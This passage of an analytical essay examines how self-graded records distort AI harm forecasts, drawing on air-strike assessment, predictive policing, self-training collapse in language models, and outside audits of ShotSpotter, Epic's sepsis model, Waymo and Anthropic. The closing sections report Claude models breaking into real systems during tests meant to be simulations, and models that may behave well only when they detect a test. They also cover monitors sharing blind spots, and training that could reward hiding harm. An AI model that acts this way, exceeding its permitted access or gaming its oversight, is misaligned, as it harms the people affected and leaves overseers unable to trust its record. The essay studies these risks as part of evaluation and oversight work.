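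Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with nine judges and 39 other models. Their measure of similarity allows for the fact that good models agree simply because both are often right. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In its simplest form, the measure is

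similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so observed agreement of 91% would give a similarity of 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The judges had to decide whether written answers to 8,707 questions were right, using only their own knowledge. They tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since better models also tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Across 130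 models, more capable models also made more similar errors. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

#### How much a panel of models is worth

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. A standard formula converts k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

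k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, two judges would be equivalent to 1.4. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

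Some of the items were ambiguous enough to divide the human annotators, so not every "error" was a clear mistake, but other tests also found that models share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation between errors was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them, and averaged 0.24 between different models. A different model adds more information than a near-copy, but much less than an independent judge would. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

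In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied actual forecasts, which are closer to the task of predicting harm. Spiro asked three older models for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions about world events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure is misleading because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and both models in a pair face the same outcome, which raises the correlation even if their forecasts are unrelated. If one forecaster answered 30% to every question and another answered 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated. A fairer test would compare forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Spiro's more useful finding is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

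#### Evidence that a different model can help

In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 43% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight outside model did no better than the original model.

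Stronger evidence comes from images. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked recent models to find the right place to click on a computer screen, and treated disagreement between two answers as a warning. Asking GPT-6.1 a second time caught 17% of its misses, while asking a cheaper outside model caught 61% but raised more alarms. On 600 screens, a system that chose among three models' answers cut the miss rate from 13.7% to 9.3%. Zooming in on part of the screen also helped some models a lot, much as the large screen in Qatar helped the analysts of the Ramadi strike.

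In all of these tests, the missing item could have been found. Shi and colleagues also say that some objects are persistently hard for a model to report, and that different models partly share these difficulties.

#### What carries over to video of a strike

None of these experiments used video of air strikes, and there appears to be no public test of whether two models miss the same victims. The numbers from exam questions probably don't apply directly to video, because many models may choose the same plausible wrong option on an exam, but a reviewer watching a collapsed building has no list of options to choose from. Many of the models tested were also more than a year old by late 2026.

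*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), the closest work on photographs, found that models made related errors. It tested 17 models from eight families on questions about pictures. On the main set of 20,001 questions, the correlation between models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Together, the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

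A person and a model may complement each other better than two models do. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested image recognition under unfamiliar conditions, found that agreement between human and machine errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. Bugaud used a different measure and different images, so these figures don't show that a human reviewer would add more than a second model.

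When AI models check an air strike for civilian harm, the evidence they are given may matter more than the choice of model. Suppose 100 strikes harmed civilians and the video afterwards shows some sign of the victims in 40 of them. Suppose also that each model detects 70% of the visible cases and that the models' errors are independent. One model would find 28 cases, two would find about 36 and ten would find nearly all 40. Adding more models would not find the other 60, because the video shows no sign of those victims. In that situation, giving the same model hospital records and witness statements could easily be a better check than giving a different model the same video.

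### When agreement is a good sign

When a forecast and a record both show no harm, it is usually because nobody was hurt. In the three areas that Khan and Gopal surveyed, about four in five air strikes killed no civilians. For those strikes, a forecast of no civilian deaths would have been correct, and so would a record of none.

Agreement between the forecast and the record is stronger evidence when the reviewer could see more of the harm. In the invented example, the record shows no harm for 950 of the 1,000 vehicle strikes, and 900 of those (95%) were harmless. It shows no harm for 994 of the house strikes, but only 700 of those (70%) were harmless. Someone who knew only that the forecast and the record agreed would therefore have more reason to trust them about vehicles than about houses.

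Agreement that civilians died is also more convincing than agreement that none did. If planners expect two deaths and reviewers then identify two victims, a shared failure to see people can't explain the match. The military's tolls roughly matched outside reporting in the accepted cases that began with a ground investigation by journalists or aid groups, which made up about 37% of the total. These tolls are probably close to right, but the match doesn't independently confirm them, because the military started from the outsiders' findings. In the other accepted cases that the Times checked, the Times counted nearly twice as many deaths as the military did.

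Some warning signs can be found without visiting the site. One is a recorded rate of harm that is lowest where people are hardest to see, such as a lower rate for houses in a crowded district than for cars on an open road. This could also happen if planners took special care with houses, so it is a reason to investigate, not proof that harm was missed. Another sign is a finding of "no harm" that relies on the forecast itself or on a few seconds of video, as in Zerai. If reviewers change their findings after talking to witnesses but rarely after rewatching the same footage, the camera's limits are a more likely cause of the original errors than carelessness.

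The military could also test directly for related errors, because its assessments generally include the casualty estimate from before the strike. An analyst could take the harmful strikes that outsiders found independently and compare how often the military failed to record the harm when the estimate was low and when it was high. Similar rates would suggest an undercount unrelated to the estimates, while a much higher rate among low-estimate strikes would suggest concealment or a blind spot shared by the estimates and the assessments. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. It would leave out many hurried strikes, which often had no formal estimate.

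## What happens when a system learns from its own record

The argument from calibration also requires the graded cases to be representative of the cases the system will forecast. This is plausible if the forecaster only watches, but doubtful once commanders act on the forecasts, because their decisions then determine which cases enter the record. If developers retrain the system on that record, an error in one round can carry over into the next.

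No military is known to run such a loop with harm forecasts, so the best evidence comes from medicine, policing and the training of language models.

### One round of the loop

In the invented example, 10% of strikes on vehicles and 30% of strikes on houses cause harm. A system trained on the record forecasts 5% for vehicles and 0.6% for houses, because the record shows only 2% of the harmful strikes on houses.

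Suppose the force carries out 1,000 strikes a year and could attack each target either in his car or at home. In the first year it ignores the forecasts and splits the strikes evenly. In the second year commanders always choose the option with the lower forecast, which is always the home, so every strike hits a house. Reviewers write down what they see in the usual video, and developers use the results as new training labels.

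| | First year: half vehicles, half houses | Second year: all houses |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that harmed civilians | 200 | 300 |
| Strikes recorded as harmful | 28 | 6 |
| Brier score on the record | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Brier score on the truth | 0.194 | 0.296 |

Recorded harm falls by 79% while true harm rises by half. The forecasts also appear to improve, because their Brier score on the record falls. Anyone who saw only the record would conclude that the system had made the force much safer.

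Retraining doesn't correct the error. The forecast for houses was 0.6%, and the record shows harm in six of 1,000 house strikes, so the new model makes the same forecast based on more data. It also receives no new data about vehicles.

Even a partial switch from vehicles to houses increases harm. Every 100 strikes moved add 20 harmful strikes, although the recorded number falls by about four. The same loop would reduce harm if the recorded harm rates were in the correct order. If the system detected 50% of harmful strikes on both types of target, it would forecast harm in 5% of vehicle strikes and 15% of house strikes. Commanders would then choose vehicles, and harmful strikes would fall from 200 to 100.

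### Strikes that never happen

When a commander cancels a strike, there is no outcome to record. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of hiring, where an employer learns how well a candidate does the job only by hiring them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes the same problem with bail, because only defendants whom a judge releases can miss a court date.

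Users of a model trained on such outcomes want P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of harm given the information the model has about a case. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the model instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), which is the same probability restricted to cases where somebody decided to act.

A system that learns from its own record can mislead commanders even if the record is perfect. Suppose commanders consider 1,000 strikes on houses, 300 of which would harm civilians. At 200 of the houses they see children outside and cancel, which prevents 180 harmful strikes. The other 800 strikes go ahead and 120 of them harm civilians, so the rate in a complete record is 15%. That is the right forecast for strikes that pass the commanders' check. If the force came to trust the model and dropped the check, the rate would be 30%.

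The model can't account for the children if nobody logged them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers, such as judges, who see more than the record contains. Its method then gives only a range of possible answers. A single answer requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded details, the decision to act is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of leading to action. The first assumption fails when commanders cancel attacks because of unlogged children, and the second fails when a force stops attacking vehicles.

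A bank could deal with this by approving a few loans it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. A force can't carry out strikes it considers too dangerous just to learn what would have happened. But it can log every cancelled strike and the reason for cancelling it, so that developers at least know which cases are missing.

### Looking harder where harm is already suspected

Even among strikes that do happen, investigators may look most closely at those that already seem suspicious. This leads to an error that medical researchers call verification bias. For example, doctors screen men for prostate cancer with a blood test and usually recommend a biopsy, which is more reliable, only when the result is above a threshold. They therefore learn little about how many cancers the blood test misses.

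Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system rates 100 strikes as risky and 900 as safe. Investigators visit every site in the risky group but only a tenth of those in the safe group, and they find all the harm that occurred at each site they visit.

| | Rated risky | Rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 900 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | 40 | 90 |
| Sites visited | 100 | 90 |
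| Harmful strikes found | 40 | 9 |

Investigators found 49 harmful strikes, and the system had rated 40 of them (82%) as risky. It had rated only 31% of all 130 harmful strikes as risky. The bias is reversed for harmless strikes. The system correctly rated 93% of them as safe, but only 57% of the ones investigators visited.

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that uses the visited cases to estimate outcomes in the others. Investigators found harm at nine of the 90 sites they visited in the safe group, so the corrected estimate is harm at 90 of the group's 900 sites. That gives the right answer of 31% if the visited sites are typical of their group. They wouldn't be typical if investigators had gone only where relatives or journalists reported deaths.

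The correction is also unreliable when a test misses very few cases, as simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* showed. If only 1% of the strikes in the safe group had harmed civilians, investigators who visited 90 of them would have a 40% chance of finding no harm and concluding that the system had missed no harm.

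Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had it.

Verification bias can also worsen when a system learns from its own record. If the force counts every unvisited site as harmless, its record shows harm in nine of the 900 strikes in the safe group, or 1% instead of 10%. Developers who retrain on that record will lower the forecasts for similar strikes, and investigators who use the forecasts to decide where to go will visit even fewer of them.

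### Forecasts that change the outcome

If software gives a strike a 40% chance of harming civilians, a commander may wait until the family next door has left. Nobody is hurt, and the system then counts that outcome against a forecast that may have saved lives. Traffic forecasts can also turn out wrong because drivers respond to them by avoiding the roads where they expect delays.

Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a repeated process in which developers fit a model and its use then changes the data. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought such effects made economic forecasting impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), later scholars replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

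For example, suppose that strikes harm civilians 30% of the time when commanders expect no harm, and that commanders take more care as the forecast rises:

true rate = 30% − ½ × forecast

A forecast of 20% then leads to a true rate of 20%, so it is accurate. A system that developers repeatedly retrain on complete outcomes will settle at that forecast. If the record includes only half of the harm, the system will instead settle at 12%. The lower forecast makes commanders less careful, which raises the true rate from 20% to 24%. The record shows half of that, 12%, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated to the record even though it is half the true rate.

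Accuracy isn't always the best goal either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always possible, no matter how forecasts affect outcomes, but shows that they are often undesirable. In the example, a forecast of 30% for every strike would be wrong, because the true rate would fall to 15%, but it would lead to less harm than the accurate forecast of 20%.

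### Patrols that confirm their own forecasts

Researchers have studied the full loop most closely in policing. The US company PredPol sold software that forecast crime from the type, place and time of past crimes. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would mostly have sent police back to the areas that already dominated their records.

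Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm assigned an increasingly high probability to most crime being in the places it had targeted. They concluded that such software was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

Critics pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the loop depends on neither point, because even a representative record becomes unrepresentative once forecasts direct the patrols. This is a good reply about the mechanism, but the study can't show how large the effect was in practice, because it assumed the 20% and, as The Markup (2021) notes, didn't use forecasts that PredPol had given to any police force.

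In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved that the loop can run away even if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Their model is an urn of red and black balls, where each colour represents one of two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

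If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually receives all the patrols. Each discovery makes another visit to the same area more likely, so a small difference keeps growing. If the rates are equal, the division of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and the police never learn that the areas are alike. Crimes that residents report reduce the error but don't remove it.

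Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The share of patrols multiplied by the share of discoveries counted is then 0.09 in both areas, so areas with equal crime rates influence the software equally. In simulations with the Oakland data, this brought the patrols close to the correct division.

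The remedy corrects for how often officers visit each place, but it works only if they find crime at its true rate once they arrive. It would therefore not correct the harm forecasts for vehicles and houses. Reweighting the strikes would recover the recorded rates of 5% for vehicles and 0.6% for houses, which still make houses look safer.

### Language models that grade their own answers

Developers often improve language models by giving them maths problems and rewarding correct answers. Without an answer key, they can have a model answer each problem many times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward every answer that matches. The model then produces both the answers and the labels used to grade them.

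This can work very well at first, because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a maths model on three sets of problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. At its best, the model scored about twice as high on new problems as before training. With two of the three sets, it roughly matched a model trained on the true answers.

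With the third set, which contained more than 17,000 hard problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started giving almost the same final answer to every question. That earned nearly the maximum reward, because the reward measured only whether the answers agreed.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern with five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. All five produced early gains followed by decline, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 training steps.

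He and colleagues explain this with a formula. If a share p of the model's answers match the most common one, each update moves that share towards

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on the training settings. If k is 2 and each update goes all the way, a share of 60% becomes 75% and then 86%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is right, so training strengthens correct and incorrect majorities alike.

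The results also depend on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting produced lasting gains only in models with extra training in mathematics. Another model improved on science questions at first, but its performance collapsed after 500 training steps.

#### Why some wrong labels do little damage

A model can learn even when many of its labels are wrong, if the errors are unrelated. Each training step combines corrections from hundreds of problems, so errors specific to one problem tend to cancel out, while errors with a common cause add up. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this by scoring how closely the direction of training matched the direction that true labels would give, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means the two are unrelated.

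The score stayed at about 1 when about 20% of the labels were reversed at random, but fell to 0.29 when the same share was reversed according to answer length. When the length rule reversed about 30% of the labels, the score became negative, so training moved the model away from correct answers.

A system that learns from its own harm record would learn the wrong ranking of strikes from shared blind spots in the record, but not from random misses.

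Unrelated errors still make training less effective. Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote labels had errors of this kind, but true labels produced a better model. On a test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true ones.

Most of these experiments used small models and questions with short, definite answers, so a harm forecaster would probably not fail by repeating one number. The more general warning is that the rising reward looked like success, and only checking against outside answers showed that accuracy was falling.

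### Drift and optimisation

In the example of vehicles and houses, nobody tries to make the record look good. Commanders choose the option that seems safer, reviewers report what they see, and developers fit the model to the record. Harm increases through drift, which requires neither bad intent nor a reward for low numbers.

The language models collapsed because training favoured whatever increased the reward. The same could happen to a system that developers rewarded for low recorded harm. If 300 of 1,000 house strikes harm civilians and the record shows six of them, that count could fall to three because the system prevented half of the harmful strikes, or because the detection rate fell from 2% to 1%, perhaps as the drone left sooner after each strike. Both changes would earn the same reward, and the second may be much easier. Training would reinforce any habit that happened to shorten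 the drone's video, even if the system had no concept of deception.

Better sensors over houses would help a lot against drift, because the next model would learn from a more accurate record. They would help less against optimisation if the system also controlled the sensors, since training could then favour new ways of missing people. A system with that kind of reward should not decide where cameras point, which reports get a review or when a review ends.

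### What stops the loop

Encouraging a model to keep trying different answers is not enough on its own to correct its errors. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) proved that training methods which do this while treating all answers alike can keep the right answer among those the model tries, but cannot correct a wrong majority. Similarly, a force that kept attacking some vehicles would get new data about vehicles but learn nothing about uncounted deaths in houses.

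In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a variant of majority voting that also compares answers to rephrased questions produced labels that stayed accurate, while those from ordinary majority voting became much worse. So systems that make their own labels don't always collapse. But rephrasing a question can only expose mistakes that depend on the wording, and a second description of the same drone video would not reveal anyone under a roof.

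Shafayat and colleagues stabilised training by taking all the labels from a fixed copy of the original model. This breaks the loop because the labels no longer change with the model, but it also preserves the original mistakes. A fixed assessor that missed 98% of the harm in houses would keep missing it.

Outside labels can correct such mistakes, and a small number may be enough to show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the problems in their largest set, with their true answers, and used them to stop training near peak performance. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that self-made labels became steadily less accurate before the model's performance fell sharply, so checking the labels regularly could give an early warning.

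Wang and colleagues got better results when they obtained true answers for 20% of the problems, chosen by a method that looked for the most damaging errors. When they chose problems at random, training still collapsed because many wrong labels remained. Removing all the wrong labels kept performance stable.

Measuring what a harm record misses still requires investigating some strikes chosen at random. Random selection gives strikes that the system rated safe a known chance of a visit, whether or not anyone reported deaths. Developers would then have to use the results to correct or discard the unreliable parts of the record, because adding a few accurate cases to thousands of bad ones might change very little.

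Developers also need a frozen evaluation set, a fixed collection of past strikes that never enters the training data and whose outcomes outsiders have established. If the set contained 100 typical vehicle strikes and 100 typical house strikes from the invented example, the system would forecast between five and six harmful strikes, while the investigators would have found 40. Developers could repeat this test with every new version, and improvements in the force's own record would not affect the answer.

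The set would become less useful as the war moved to new places or the force changed its tactics, so outsiders would need to assemble new ones from time to time. Someone would also need the authority to withdraw the system if it failed the test, even if its own record showed its best results so far.

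## Outside checks on self-measured accuracy beyond the military

Companies also publish accuracy figures based on outcomes that they recorded or defined themselves, and outsiders have checked several of these figures, with mixed results. A gunshot detector's 97% accuracy figure depended on customers noticing and reporting its mistakes. A robotaxi company's crash figures have so far been consistent with insurance claims.

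### Gunfire alerts from ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire in city streets. Software picks out possible shots, a reviewer at the company checks the sound, and police receive an alert, ideally within 60 seconds of the shot. The system detects events instead of forecasting them, but the company can grade its accuracy itself in the same way. The company, now called SoundThinking, said the system was 97% accurate across all its customers in 2019 and 2020, and that 0.5% of detections were false positives, with no gunfire.

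ShotSpotter's accuracy figures come from customers' complaints. According to an audit that the company commissioned from the data firm Edgeworth Analytics, ShotSpotter analyses clients' reports of possible errors, decides whether an error occurred, and records the errors it finds. The company stresses that the accuracy rate comes directly from police reporting. But an alert counts as correct if nobody complains about it, and officers who find an empty street often can't tell whether a gunman has left or a car backfired.

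Outside reviews instead compared the alerts with what police found. A 2021 study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, found that police turned up no gun-related crime after 89% of alerts in Chicago and reported no crime at all after 86%, according to a summary from the University of Michigan (2026). The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, audited the police department's use of the system. *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) reports that officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 122 of them (13%) as shootings. They judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. In the best month the auditors examined, the confirmed share was 20%, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication.

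The company replied that the auditors had used the wrong measure, because missing evidence does not prove that there was no gunfire. This is a good objection, since people who fire a gun may hit nothing, pick up the casings and drive away before anyone calls the police. Police records can miss gunfire just as military records can miss deaths, so it would be wrong to conclude that 87% of the alerts were false. The police data can only place the system's accuracy between 13%, if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, and 95%, if all of them were.

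The 47 unfounded alerts are harder for the company to explain. They are 5% of the total, ten times the claimed false-positive rate. However, the claim covers earlier years and many other cities, and officers may sometimes have been wrong to call an alert unfounded.

Edgeworth Analytics tested whether lazy reporting could explain the low error rate. It said in a press release that clients varied in how intensively they reported potential errors, but that the accuracy rate did not appear sensitive to this. If many clients were failing to report obvious mistakes, the diligent ones should have shown lower accuracy, so this is some evidence for SoundThinking. It doesn't address mistakes that even a diligent officer can't recognise. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the charge that the audit is unreliable and disputes the claim that the company has never published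 results from validation testing.

New York's contract made the problem worse. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the contract's performance targets focused on missed shootings, and the company met them most of the time. The targets did not measure how many alerts proved to be shootings, so a system that sent an alert for every loud bang would do very well on them. The comptroller later refused to register a renewal of the contract. The audit was only part of the reason, since *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* cites breaches of procurement rules as well as the lack of any penalty for false positives.

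A detector may also weaken the records that outsiders would use to check it. The University of Michigan summary attributes a drop in emergency calls to less reporting of gun crime rather than less gun crime. If residents stop calling because they assume the microphones have picked up the shots, outsiders will have fewer calls to compare with the alerts.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, sells a model that repeatedly estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported a ranking score of 76–83% for the first version; random guessing would score 50%.

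Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. It gave a stay with sepsis a higher risk score than a stay without it 63% of the time. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one in eight alerted patients had the condition.

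The gap came largely from how each side defined the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A patient whose doctors never recognised the sepsis could therefore count as healthy. Singh thought Epic had measured something of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse it of getting its analysis wrong.

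The first model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors were already worried, which gives little warning. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this by grading only the predictions made before clinicians acted. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the score was 53%, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

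#### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and each hospital system trains or tunes it on its own patients. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic said it began the work in February 2021, before the critical study appeared, so the outside check may not have prompted the new model.

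This time, outside testing supported the developer's figures. Epic reported ranking scores of 83–86% for its updated model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found scores of 82–92% across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The first model scored 65–84% in the same systems, which overlaps with Epic's original claim for it. Earlier outside tests had ranged from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The 63% from Michigan was therefore a fair result for one hospital and one definition, but it doesn't describe the model's accuracy everywhere.

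In those four systems, the alerts could have prompted doctors to order the tests and drugs that define a case of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the model in a Massachusetts hospital system without showing clinicians the scores. The predictions scored 89% under Sepsis-3, slightly above Epic's range. The same predictions scored 94% and 85% under two other definitions.

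The outside tests still share a weakness with Epic's own. Their version of Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is recorded as not having it. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this. Although the hospitals are independent of Epic, their tests can't detect when the model misses a patient whom the doctors also missed. Dutta and colleagues found a hint that this matters. When they graded only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the score fell from 89% to 75%. Stopping at blood cultures or antibiotics instead did not cause a similar drop.

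On Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues also left patients who developed sepsis in the first hour out of the grading, because the model is unreliable then if no blood count is available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases in one health system and 30% in another. A hospital that wants early warnings would probably care a great deal about them.

The results support the model's ranking more than its probabilities. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and Dutta and colleagues judged the calibration relatively poor. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first model, and 95 were using the second.

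### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A city deciding whether to admit the cars will use this measured rate as a forecast.

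The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of driverless cars since 2021. It publishes the reports, so anyone can recalculate Waymo's rates. But Waymo writes its own reports, so if they match its analysis, that mostly confirms the arithmetic. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise, a rival, $1.5 million for omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. That crash was already in the news, and an unreported minor injury would be much harder to discover.

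Still, Waymo would have to have missed 82% of its injury crashes to be no safer than human drivers. Its recorded rate is 18% of the human rate. If it had recorded only half of its injury crashes, its true rate would be 36% of the human rate, which is still a 64% reduction.

The human crash rate is uncertain too. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo's published method raises the human rate to allow for this. Removing that adjustment entirely would lower the 82% reduction to about 74%. If Waymo also missed half of its own crashes, the reduction would be 47%.

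#### Insurance claims

Liability insurance claims provide a more independent record, because they come from people who say a Waymo car hurt them or damaged their property. These people don't need the car's sensors to know about the crash, and they have a financial reason to report it. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with a benchmark from the insurer Swiss Re.

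| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Two injury claims is a very small number, but even the top of the 95% interval, about seven claims, would be a 72% reduction. The study was not fully independent, since Waymo employees worked on it with Swiss Re. It covers less than a tenth of the 270 million miles, and none of the most recent ones. Claims also depend on who was to blame, while Waymo's own analysis counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 92% and 82% figures measure different things. Both are still reductions, and the errors in each have largely different causes.

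Neither comparison provides much evidence about deaths. At the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a harm forecast. The company concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic trained the models and supplied most of the evidence about how they behave. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by the company's own model, Claude.

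METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checked the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

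A conclusion can be right even if the method behind it is weak. If Anthropic's tests would have given a reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, that result is almost no evidence that the risk is low. METR did not say the tests were that uninformative, but its agreement with Anthropic's conclusion rests on what the models can't yet do, and that support will weaken as they improve.

The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that a forecast was accurate. If the risk had been 5%, there was still a 95% chance that none would occur. Waymo can draw on millions of miles of driving, but a company forecasting a catastrophe has to rely on indirect signs, such as tests and smaller incidents. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaved well only when it noticed a test could skew both the forecast and the evidence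 used to check it.

#### The fourth incident

Anthropic's search for smaller incidents shows how an outside check can help before the checker has read anything. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

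The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the known incidents may be easier to find than unknown ones. Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude also risks a shared blind spot, although the first stage relied on simpler signs.

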